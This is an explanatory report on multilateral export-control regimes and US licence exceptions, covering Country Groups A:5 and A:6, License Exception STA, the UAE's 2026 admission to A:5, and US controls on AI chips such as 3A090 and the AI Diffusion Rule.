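# Export-control regimes and US licence exceptions for countries that do not belong to them

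## What export-control regimes are and how a country joins one

Export-control regimes are informal groups of supplier states that agree on lists of sensitive goods, which each member then controls through its own law. The United States has usually kept its widest licence exceptions for members. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) belongs to none of these regimes, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) added it in July 2026 to Country Group A:5, the destinations with the most generous exceptions under US rules.

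### Licences and dual-use goods

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Most goods don't need one. A government that controls exports publishes a list of sensitive items, usually with technical thresholds for each, and an exporter whose product matches an entry has to check whether the destination requires a licence. If it does, the exporter applies, giving the item, quantity, buyer, final user and intended use. Officials then approve the application, attach conditions or refuse it. In the United States, these officials work at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Software and technical know-how count as exports too, so sending a design file abroad can require a licence.

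Checking every sale this way is slow, and many sales are routine, so governments also issue standing permissions. A global licence lets one named exporter ship unlimited quantities of specified goods to a set of countries or users. A general licence, called a licence exception in the US, is open to any exporter that meets its conditions. The item stays on the control list, and the exporter still has to keep records and may have to file reports. But no official reviews the individual sale before the goods leave, so it matters a great deal which countries an exception covers.

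Much of what governments control this way is dual-use goods, software and technology. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe dual-use items as those designed for civilian purposes that can also help someone develop, produce or use conventional arms or weapons of mass destruction. Farmers fumigate soil with chloropicrin, for example, but it is also a choking agent. In June 2026 the Australia Group (2026), the regime for chemical and biological items, expressed grave concern about the chemical's alleged use against Ukraine and urged all countries to control its export strictly.

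Export controls differ from sanctions in target and purpose, although the two have become harder to tell apart. According to Bromley and Maletta, export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared aims such as non-proliferation, while sanctions target a particular state or user to change its behaviour. They also note that instruments such as United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 legally require states to regulate the trade that export controls cover. This duty applies to every state, whether or not it has joined a regime.

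### The four regimes

Four regimes now exist, each for a different class of weapon.

| Regime | Began | Coverage | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology, with related dual-use items | 48 governments |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment usable for chemical or biological weapons | 42 countries and the European Union |
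| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, with related dual-use items | 35 countries |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 countries |

Two of the regimes began after civilian trade had contributed to weapons programmes. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group the following year. The Australia Group began after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made using ingredients and equipment it had bought through ordinary trade. The G7 governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime out of a more general fear that missiles able to carry nuclear warheads would spread, and its members later widened the aim to include missiles for chemical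 and biological warheads.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has the longest history of the regimes, counting its predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Western states founded CoCom in 1949, largely to stop strategic technology from reaching the Soviet Union and its allies, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). A member could sell the most tightly controlled goods to the Eastern bloc only if all the other members consented. After the Cold War ended, the 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind CoCom up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history. They kept using its control lists at home while they negotiated a replacement, for a time called the "New Forum". Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, all targets of CoCom's controls a few years earlier, joined the talks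 in September 1995. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off without agreement. It resumed in July, when 33 founding members settled the basic text, and the new lists took effect that November.

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement's basic text is the Initial Elements, which its *Basic Documents* (2015) reproduce with later amendments. The text is short and reads more like a statement of shared practice than a treaty. Parliaments do not have to ratify it, and it creates no court, inspectors or penalties. A small secretariat in Vienna supports the members, who meet in plenary at least once a year.

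Members make all decisions by consensus, including those on the budget, the admission of new members and every change to the control lists. A single government can therefore block any of them, as Russia has recently done with new list entries.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has two control lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. Members choose dual-use items by considering whether they are a "major or key" element in making, using or improving military equipment. They also consider whether buyers could get the item from countries outside the group, whether governments could control its export in practice, whether it can be specified clearly, and whether another regime already covers it. The dual-use list includes a Sensitive List of items directly tied to advanced conventional weapons, which in turn includes a Very Sensitive List of items essential to the most advanced ones. Members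 revise the lists regularly. According to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they updated entries that year on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, and dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that no longer had military significance.

Members commit to controlling everything on the lists, but Russia and Ukraine state in a footnote that they view the dual-use list as a reference for selecting goods. France was also named in the footnote until it asked to be removed in 2009.

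Members have not agreed on whom to sell to. Each state has "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to allow or refuse a transfer, which is the largest break with CoCom. Two members with identical lists can treat the same customer in opposite ways without either breaching any commitment.

Members cannot veto one another's exports, but they share information about them. Suppose a Japanese company asks to sell a laser on the Sensitive List to a firm in a country outside the Arrangement, and Japan refuses for reasons related to the Arrangement's purposes. Japan then notifies all the other members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. Its notice normally gives the item, the quantity, the would-be buyer, the stated use and the reason for refusal. A year later, a Canadian company applies to make essentially the same sale. Canada may approve it but must then notify the other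 members within the same time limits, because Japan's refusal is less than three years old. Canada does not have to consult Japan beforehand and faces no penalty for approving the sale.

For dual-use items not classed as Sensitive or Very Sensitive, members report only twice-yearly totals of the licences they refuse. For items in those two classes, they also report twice-yearly totals of approved licences or completed transfers, showing the destination country but not necessarily the buyer. Every six months, members exchange figures on deliveries of major conventional arms, from battle tanks to portable missiles. They keep all this information confidential.

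These notifications cover only sales to non-members, so a Japanese sale to Canada generates none. When a country joins, the other members stop reporting their sales to it, and it can see what they report about sales to non-members. Members don't have to supply one another, though a good record of keeping the commitments may well count in a buyer's favour.

### Getting in

The Wassenaar Arrangement is open in principle to any state that meets its criteria. Existing members consider whether the applicant makes or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference in its national controls, and whether those controls are "fully effective". They also look at its wider non-proliferation policy, including its adherence to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to the other three regimes' policies, control lists and, where applicable,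 guidelines. Because the criterion is adherence, an applicant need not already be a member of the other regimes.

Guidelines that the members adopted in 2014 explain what an application should contain, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) includes them in its compendium of best-practice texts. They encourage the applicant to assemble a dossier covering:

- the controlled goods it produces, the number of export licences it has issued in recent years and the countries its controlled exports go to;
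- its role as a transit or transshipment country;
- its laws, including how it keeps its lists up to date and whether it can control unlisted goods bound for a dangerous use;
- how its agencies assess the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of goods to a user, use or country for which nobody authorised them;
- its penalties, its enforcement agencies and its treaty commitments.

Members then assess the application at their own discretion and admit a country only by consensus. The regimes' texts set no timetable and no qualifying score. Members take the listed criteria into account but may also consider other factors, so a country can meet every criterion and still wait for admission.

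China applied to Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the missile regime in the 2000s. Bromley and Maletta report that the applications stalled because members still had concerns about China's proliferation record, and that China then lost interest. A diplomatic source told The Star in February 2026 that members such as Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan could hold "different views" on a Chinese application to Wassenaar. Wassenaar had 41 members in January 2015 and 42 in December 2025, and India is the only addition. At the December 2025 plenary, members reviewed the progress of pending applications but did not publicly name the applicants.

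The other three regimes also admit members by consensus, but their criteria differ. The Australia Group accepts a state that manufactures, exports or transships the items it controls. Wassenaar's equivalent criterion omits transshippers, which could matter to a trading hub with little industry of its own. The Australia Group also expects a new member to implement its guidelines, punish violations, and set up channels for exchanging information, including a system for reporting refusals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether an applicant can supply nuclear items and whether it belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent pact. The missile regime has no comparable published checklist, and its members mainly consider whether admitting a country would strengthen their efforts.

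Membership of one regime does not reliably predict membership of the others, because each has different admission tests and its own politics. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India belongs to the other three regimes but remains outside that group, mainly because it has refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The regimes also differ in what they require of a member that wants to approve essentially the same export another member has refused. Wassenaar members only have to report the approval, so the refusing government may not hear of the sale until two months after the licence is issued. In the other three regimes, the member is supposed to consult the refusing government before approving the export, which gives that government a chance to explain its refusal. Export-control officials call this a "no-undercut" rule. After the consultation, the member may still approve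 the export.

### Adopting the lists from outside

A country can control the same goods as a regime without joining it. All four regimes publish their control lists, which Bromley and Maletta call the main reference points for the controls of many non-members as well as members. A government can copy a list into its own law without anyone's consent.

The European Union does this for its member states collectively. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list to match decisions that three of the regimes had made the year before, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. The list is law in every member state, including Cyprus, the only one that does not belong to Wassenaar. Cypriot exporters therefore need authorisation for the goods on Wassenaar's dual-use list, although Cyprus does not take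 part in writing it.

Some regimes offer a more formal version, unilateral adherence. A country becomes an adherent of the Australia Group by notifying the chair that it has chosen to follow the group's guidelines and common control lists, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) make this easy because they are written as a declaration by "the Government of xxx", so any government can insert its name. Few countries have become adherents, however. Albania and Montenegro declared adherence in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan ten years earlier.

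A country can adopt a regime's control lists without joining the regime. It then takes on the controls, but it has no say in what the lists contain, cannot block changes to them, and does not receive the confidential notices in which other governments describe suspicious buyers. As a result, a licensing officer in a non-member state may approve a sale without knowing that other governments have turned the same buyer down. Membership does not prove that a country's licensing is good, because members judge a country only once, when they admit it, and the Wassenaar texts contain no procedure for inspecting a member's controls afterwards or for expelling it.

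### Whether the regimes limit exceptions for non-members

The Wassenaar Arrangement's texts do not make membership a condition for receiving broad licence exceptions, so the American decision on the UAE does not breach them on that ground. The closest thing to such a condition is a set of best practices for licensing that the members adopted in 2006, which the Arrangement reprints in its compendium. Under these, a member may grant general licences or licence exceptions for items on the basic dual-use list and the Sensitive List where it "considers" that doing so "would not undermine the purposes" of the Arrangement. The exception must also be consistent with the member's own export-control law and its other international commitments. The text refers to exports to "a specified group of countries" and lets the member choose the countries.

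The safeguards in the best practices apply to exporters. Members should expect anyone who uses an exception to keep records of what they exported, where, when, in what quantity and to whom. Members may also require exporters to register or report, bar them from using the exception after warning them of a prohibited or military end use, and withdraw the right to use it. The best practices are non-binding, and the members acknowledge in the preamble that not all of them follow every practice.

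This latitude does not extend to Very Sensitive items, for which members have committed to "extreme vigilance". The matching best practices call for case-by-case licensing, with end-user checks where necessary. The United States acted on that commitment by removing Very Sensitive items from five of its licence exceptions, except in limited circumstances, as BIS explained in *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*. The best practices again distinguish between items, not between buyers in member states and buyers elsewhere.

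The other regimes follow a similar pattern. The Australia Group's guidelines cover transfers to any destination and let each government speed up licensing for states it judges to have excellent non-proliferation credentials, which can include non-members. Members of the missile regime have agreed to consider all transfers of listed items case by case, including sales between members, which is hard to reconcile with standing exceptions of any kind. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main condition for supplying a country without recognised nuclear weapons is that international inspectors have access to all its nuclear activities. The group waived that condition in 2008 for India, which was not a member.

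Whether the buyer's country belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement affects what must be reported after a sale. An American exporter may ship a Sensitive List item to a non-member under a licence exception, without applying to BIS, but the United States has still committed to telling its Wassenaar partners how many such transfers take place. The EAR therefore require exporters to report to the government certain sales of sensitive items to non-members.

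## How US rules link regime membership to licence exceptions

The regimes leave each member to decide which countries its licence exceptions cover, and the United States does so in the EAR. BIS sorts countries into country groups, four of which follow the membership of the four regimes, with some omissions. The broadest exception, License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), uses Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which do not follow the membership of any regime. Even so, 41 of the 46 destinations in these two groups belong to at least two regimes.

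### Checking whether a sale needs a licence

An American exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes the items it controls. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number. Entry 6A003, for example, covers certain cameras. The 6 stands for lasers and sensors, and the A for equipment rather than software or technology.

The entry also gives BIS's reasons for controlling the item. Several of the fourteen possible reasons correspond to a regime. Items controlled for "missile technology" come from the missile regime's list, and most of those controlled for "national security" come from Wassenaar's. "Regional stability" covers items such as thermal cameras that could upset the military balance in a region. One item can have several reasons for control, and each reason points to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for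 almost every country. An X where the column meets the destination's row means the sale needs a licence for that reason.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738*, which explains the Commerce Country Chart, gives the example of a hypothetical $10,000 sale to Chad. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad's row in the chart has an X for national security but none for anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments does not apply, because the item's entry on the Commerce Control List caps it at $5,000. But the entry also allows License Exception GBS, which covers shipments to Country Group B, so the exporter then checks that exception's terms.

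Country Group B covers most of the world, including Chad, Brazil and the UAE, so the exceptions available to the group have never depended on regime membership. However, they apply to fewer items than STA does, and an item with several controls is harder to ship under any exception. If a country's row in the Commerce Country Chart has three Xs for an item, the exporter can use an exception only if it overcomes all three controls.

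The exporter still has to check the buyer and the intended use. BIS sets out ten General Prohibitions, and exceptions mainly lift those based on the item and its destination. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, no exception applies to four of them. These forbid dealing with people who have lost their export privileges, supporting weapons proliferation, breaking the terms of a licence or order, and going ahead with a sale while knowing of a violation. STA also does not override the separate rules on dangerous end uses and named end users, such as companies on BIS's Entity List. Exports to a German company on that list therefore still need the licence that BIS requires for that company, even though Germany is in A:5.

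To protect national security or foreign policy interests, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice. If goods are already at sea, it can order the carrier to unload or return them.

### The country groups

Country Group A has six columns. The first four, A:1 to A:4, are named after the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in that order. Some regime members are missing from these columns. According to footnotes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, A:1 omits Malta, Russia and Ukraine, A:2 omits Russia, and A:4 omits China, Russia and Belarus.

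A:1 remained a list of CoCom's members and a few cooperating countries until May 2015, 21 years after CoCom ceased to exist. Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) then replaced that list with the Wassenaar members, adding 22 countries, including Argentina, Iceland and Switzerland. The column is headed "Wassenaar participating states", but Iceland does not appear in BIS's own list of those states, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743—Wassenaar Arrangement Participating States*.

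Exports to a country in A:1 may not need a licence. The country chart has two columns for national security and two for regional stability, and column 1 is the stricter in each pair. In 2015 BIS aligned column 2 of both pairs with A:1. An item controlled only under those columns can therefore go to Wassenaar members such as Poland or Mexico without a licence, so the exporter does not need STA or any other exception.

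Country groups A:5 and A:6 have no headings, and had none in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* (2014). Their meaning comes from the rules that refer to them, mainly those on licence exception STA. Countries in A:5 can receive the widest range of items under STA, while those in A:6 can receive a much narrower range. BIS also refers to both groups elsewhere in the EAR, including in its rules on AI chips.

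Country Group D lists destinations of concern, which are ineligible for some licence exceptions. Most exceptions for missile-related items, for example, are unavailable for countries in D:4. A destination can be in both Group A and Group D. Israel is in A:6 but also in D:2 (nuclear), D:3 (chemical and biological) and D:4 (missile). Taiwan is in A:6 and D:3. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) listed the UAE in D:3 and D:4, but the UAE is no longer in Group D.

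### How BIS created License Exception STA

The licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) came out of a review of export controls that President Obama ordered in August 2009. The review concluded that the system was too complicated and tried to protect too much, which drew effort away from the most important items. In December 2010, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the exception in *Export Control Modernization* (2010) for destinations that posed "little risk of unauthorized uses".

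The proposal covered far more destinations than STA does today. Thirty-seven countries could have received items controlled for any of seven reasons, including national security, regional stability, and chemical and biological weapons. Albania and Israel could have received only the less sensitive items controlled for national security alone. Another 125 destinations could have received those same items if the buyer used them for civil purposes.

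Most of the 125 countries belonged to no regime. The list included Brazil, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. BIS left out Malaysia, Indonesia and the UAE, which was the only Gulf monarchy not included. It did not give its reasons for individual countries.

The final rule, *Export Control Reform Initiative* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2011), took effect in June 2011 with a much shorter list of eligible countries. BIS removed Ukraine from the top group, leaving 36 countries. It also dropped the civil-use category and moved six of its members, Hong Kong, India, Malta, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan, into the lower group with Albania and Israel. The other 119 destinations in that category were not eligible for the new exception. The eight countries in the lower group got better terms than BIS had offered the 125 in the civil-use category, because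 they did not have to limit the goods to civil use.

These two groups became A:5 and A:6. India moved up to A:5 in 2018 as part of its strategic partnership with the United States. Hong Kong is no longer in A:6, while Cyprus and Mexico have joined it. The UAE entered A:5 in July 2026, though only approved entities there can receive goods under STA.

BIS had projected that STA would replace more than 3,000 licences a year. Some companies that commented on the proposal expected to need far fewer licences, while others expected little or no change. One argued that STA offered nothing it couldn't already get from License Exception GBS and required more paperwork. BIS agreed that a company whose sales all qualified for GBS would gain nothing, but pointed out that STA covered more entries on the control list.

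### What the exporter and the buyer have to do

Under STA, an exporter does not have to contact BIS before shipping. Before the goods leave, the exporter tells the buyer each item's classification number and obtains a signed statement. In it, the buyer acknowledges that the goods are coming under STA, promises not to send them to any destination, use or user that the EAR prohibit, and agrees to hand over its records of the transaction if the US government asks for them.

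One statement can cover many shipments, but the exporter must keep a log linking each shipment to the statement that covers it. If the buyer later sends the goods to another eligible country under STA, it passes on the classification numbers and collects a statement from the next buyer. Everyone who handles the goods should therefore know what they are and where they may not go.

Another exception, APR, lets companies in certain countries reexport some US goods without asking BIS, but they can't use it for goods that arrived under STA. Otherwise, a buyer in an approved country could receive an item under STA and then send it on under APR's looser terms.

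These safeguards depend heavily on the buyer's honesty and on BIS checking records afterwards. Some commenters complained that STA shifted the burden of compliance onto the buyer. BIS replied that everyone who deals in US-controlled goods already has to follow the EAR, and that the statements only make sure they know it. That answers the legal complaint, but the exporter still has to vet the buyer.

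The duty to report Sensitive List sales to non-members of Wassenaar also applies under STA. It used to have little practical effect there, because A:6 countries can receive almost nothing on the Sensitive List and Iceland was the only A:5 country outside Wassenaar. The addition of the UAE extends the duty to more sales.

### Items that STA leaves out

BIS excludes some items from STA regardless of destination. It removed encryption items before the final rule because it had decided to deal with them separately. It excluded many pathogens and toxins, and limited others to 100 milligrams per shipment and six shipments a year to any one user. It also excluded much of the technology for making jet engines because officials couldn't find a satisfactory way to separate the most critical know-how from the rest.

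The limits are much tighter for A:6 countries, which can receive an item under STA only if national security is the sole reason it needs a licence and its entry has no exclusion paragraph. These paragraphs closely follow Wassenaar's Sensitive List, which BIS copies into Supplement No. 6 to Part 774 of the EAR. A:5 countries can receive Sensitive List items, as well as items controlled for regional stability, nuclear non-proliferation, crime control, or chemical and biological weapons.

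One commenter, which wanted to send tethered underwater vehicles to the lower group of countries, challenged the Sensitive List exclusion. It noted that Wassenaar's 2006 best practices allow licence exceptions for Sensitive List items, and that the United Kingdom already permitted such exports under an open general licence. It added that these vehicles are hard to divert to military use because they can't travel far from their support ship. BIS did not dispute any of this, but it kept the exclusion as "necessary for foreign policy reasons", even though Wassenaar did not require a limit that strict.

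An exporter of chemical plant equipment objected that it was losing business because of licensing delays, since makers of similar parts in South Korea could get a licence in one or two weeks. The exporter held about 100 licences, and most of its sales went to Taiwan, Singapore, China and Israel. BIS controls this equipment because it can be used to make chemical weapons, so countries in the lower group could not receive it under STA. BIS again cited foreign policy reasons and left the rule unchanged.

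Items controlled for missile reasons used to be ineligible for licence exceptions, even when exported to the closest allies. In 2011 two commenters asked for narrow exemptions, one for items needed in civilian nuclear reactors and the other for equipment that keeps aircraft safe in flight. BIS replied that it had no discretion to include any missile-controlled item, citing the Export Administration Act, the law behind the EAR at the time, and the US commitment to follow the missile regime's guidelines.

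In January 2026, a BIS interim rule (Federal Register, 2026) opened STA to certain missile-controlled civilian drones going to A:5 countries. BIS applies missile controls to drones that can fly at least 300 km and to drones that can spray from a tank of more than 20 litres. Either kind now qualifies for STA unless it can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, which is the missile regime's threshold for its most sensitive systems. Before the rule, exporters typically needed a licence to send these drones anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

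The same rule moved some drones with less than an hour's endurance into national security column 2, so they could go to A:1 countries without a licence. BIS expected the two changes together to save only about 30 licence applications a year. Opening a licence exception to missile-controlled items is more significant as a precedent. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has largely replaced the law that BIS relied on in 2011, but the missile regime's rule of case-by-case review still applies, and BIS did not explain in January how a standing exception is consistent with it.

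BIS went further in August 2026 with *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the US law firm Steptoe, civilian drones with less than three hours' endurance and a range under 300 km are generally no longer subject to a national security control. BIS keeps the stricter controls on those that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. The August rule also allows STA for some military drones going to A:5 countries, but BIS must first approve the particular model.

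### A drone and a thermal camera

Suppose an American company makes a survey drone that can stay in the air for four hours but fly no farther than 250 km. It falls under entry 9A012, and the control that matters is national security column 1. The entry also has an anti-terrorism control, but this requires a licence for only a handful of destinations. The company has orders from Germany, Singapore and Brazil, all of which have an X in national security column 1. The entry allows neither the low-value exception nor GBS, so the remaining option is STA.

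Germany is in A:5, so the company can ship once it has the buyer's statement. Singapore is in A:6, and the company can do the same there because national security is the only reason the sale needs a licence and entry 9A012 has no exclusion paragraph. Brazil is in neither group, so the company has to get a licence before it ships there.

Suppose the company also sells a high-performance thermal camera, listed under 6A003. BIS controls it under national security column 2 and regional stability column 1. Germany has no X in the national security column because it is in A:1, but it has one for regional stability. STA covers regional stability controls for A:5 countries such as Germany, so the company can use it to export the camera there. Singapore, an A:6 country, has an X in both columns. For A:6 countries, STA covers only the national security control, and the entry's exclusion paragraph rules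 out these cameras in any case. Exports to Brazil need a licence, as before.

| Item | Germany (A:5) | Singapore (A:6) | Brazil (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey drone: national security only | STA | STA | Individual licence |
| Thermal camera: national security and regional stability | STA | Individual licence | Individual licence |

These results assume that neither the buyer nor the intended use triggers a separate licence requirement. Singapore can receive the drone without an individual licence even though it belongs to none of the four regimes, while Brazil needs one despite belonging to both the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

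### How far membership explains the lists

Brazil and Singapore are not the only destinations whose treatment doesn't match their membership.

| Destination | Regimes it belongs to | Group for STA |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | All four | A:5 |
| India | All except the Nuclear Suppliers Group | A:5 |
| Ukraine | All four | Neither |
| Russia | All except the Australia Group | Neither |
| Mexico | All except the missile regime | A:6 |
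| South Africa | All except the Australia Group | A:6 |
| Brazil | Missile regime and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Neither |
| Albania, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan | None | A:6 |
| United Arab Emirates | None | A:5, for approved entities only |

Israel is in A:6, although some reports place it in A:5. Exporters therefore cannot use STA to send it Sensitive List items or most items with more than one control.

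Regime membership alone does not get a country into A:5. Ukraine belongs to all four regimes but is in neither STA group, although BIS proposed it for the top one in 2010. Russia's exclusion is easier to understand, because it is also in all five columns of Country Group D. Mexico and South Africa each belong to three regimes and get only the narrower A:6 treatment.

Israel, Singapore, Taiwan and Albania have had the narrower form of STA treatment since 2011 without belonging to any regime. Countries in A:5 get full treatment, and all of them except the UAE belong to at least three of the four regimes. That pattern held from the first list of 36 countries until July 2026, and it is the best evidence that BIS gave membership some weight when choosing countries.

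BIS never made regime membership a published test for eligibility. In 2011 it described the eligible destinations as a limited group with a low risk of diversion, and said that recognising such a group was consistent with US international commitments. When commenters asked about particular countries, it replied only that it had limited the lists "for foreign policy reasons". It did not publish scores, criteria for moving between groups or a procedure for countries to apply.

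Diversion risk doesn't fully explain the lists either. In a 2015 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that Mexico and South Africa "do not pose a risk of diversion", yet neither is in A:5. The same rule tightened controls on regional stability items going to Albania because the risk of diversion there was high, although Albania had been on the list of low-risk destinations for STA since 2011 and is still in A:6. The two judgements about Albania are partly compatible, because A:6 covers only the less sensitive items, and a country might be a safe destination for some goods but not for thermal cameras. Even so, it's hard to see how a ranking by diversion risk alone would put Albania and South Africa in the same group.

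Foreign policy probably explains much of what regime membership does not. Albania is a NATO member, and Israel and Taiwan are close security partners of the United States. But this explanation fits almost any list. Most A:5 countries are regime members and American allies with developed export-control systems, so their inclusion can't show which of these qualities BIS was rewarding.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 favours coordinating controls with the multilateral regimes in its statement of policy, but it does not limit licence exceptions to their members. In its January 2026 drone rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Act authorises it to keep a list of controlled items, require licences or other authorisations, and take any other necessary action that the law doesn't prohibit. BIS can also issue a final rule without first asking for public comment. It can therefore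 move a country into or out of Country Group A:5 without a vote in Congress or the consent of any regime.

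## How US controls on AI chips sort countries

Country groups mainly determine whether an exporter needs a licence at all for AI chips, whereas for most controlled goods they determine which licence exceptions the exporter can use. BIS introduced the AI chip controls in 2022 and has since changed the list of affected countries several times, usually without reference to regime membership.

### What entries 3A090 and 4A090 cover

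Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain them. Several other entries, including those for encryption equipment, have a ".z" paragraph for products that also meet the chip thresholds. A server that meets the thresholds and encrypts data therefore stays under the AI chip rules even though it belongs in another entry.

BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

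TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The formula has a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, and the bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

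The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one. The thresholds below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the thresholds in any one row.

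| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, so the controls don't cover most gaming graphics cards. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips rely on, but only for exports to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, which include China.

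The controls also apply to many chips that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment can be subject to the EAR.

### Why joining a regime would not cover these chips

The Wassenaar Arrangement has long controlled powerful computers, but by a different measure. Its members adopted the Adjusted Peak Performance formula in December 2005, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula counts calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind used in scientific simulation. AI chips mostly calculate with much shorter numbers, so the formula is a poor guide to their value for AI.

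None of the four regimes appears to have an entry equivalent to 3A090 or 4A090. The US rules also suggest this, because items from Wassenaar's list normally carry a national security control, while BIS controls the chips for regional stability. The eCFR's *Regional stability*, the online text of the regulation, describes this as a control "in support of U.S. foreign policy". Some AI servers may still be on Wassenaar's list for another reason, such as encryption, but Wassenaar's members have no duty to control them for their AI performance.

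Joining Wassenaar would therefore not by itself oblige a country to control AI chips. If the UAE joined, it could apply every entry on both Wassenaar lists and still let H100s be shipped to China without breaking any commitment to the other members. The shipment could violate US law, because the EAR cover reexports, but stopping it would depend on US enforcement or on a control the UAE had chosen to adopt. Wassenaar could add an entry for AI chips only if every member, including Russia, agreed.

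For these chips, then, membership is only indirect evidence. It suggests that a country has a licensing system it could use to control them.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The first controls were aimed at one country, China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), parts of which took effect on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send advanced chips there. It also restricted sales to certain companies on the Entity List and exports of chipmaking equipment. BIS feared that China would use the chips to modernise its military, design weapons and run mass surveillance.

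A year later, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original thresholds with the simpler paragraphs .a and .b. BIS also extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for destinations also in A:5 or A:6. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country now needed a licence wherever it was located, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by taking delivery in Singapore.

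BIS had created these country groups for other purposes. AI chips sold to the UAE needed a licence because the country was in D:4, the group for missile concerns. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt because it was in A:6. Brazil and Singapore were in none of the three D groups, so sales to most buyers there needed no licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to replace this arrangement with a worldwide one. It argued in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that sending advanced chips or AI models anywhere abroad carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is in an allied country with strong export controls. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. Companies would need a licence to send 3A090.a chips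 to any country, and BIS would ease the requirement according to the destination. The rule also created a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

Eighteen foreign destinations received the best terms. Ten were EU members: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies in these places could buy chips under a new exception, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, if they certified that they would not pass the chips to prohibited users or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. The company's headquarters and ultimate parent also had to be in a favoured destination, so a Polish company's data centre in Germany would not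 have qualified.

BIS gave two criteria for choosing these places. The government had to have measures to prevent diversion, and the place had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the shared interests of the United States and its allies. Regime membership was not a criterion. BIS chose Taiwan, which belongs to none of the regimes, and left out Poland and Switzerland, which belong to all four. The list included only 17 of the 37 countries then in A:5.

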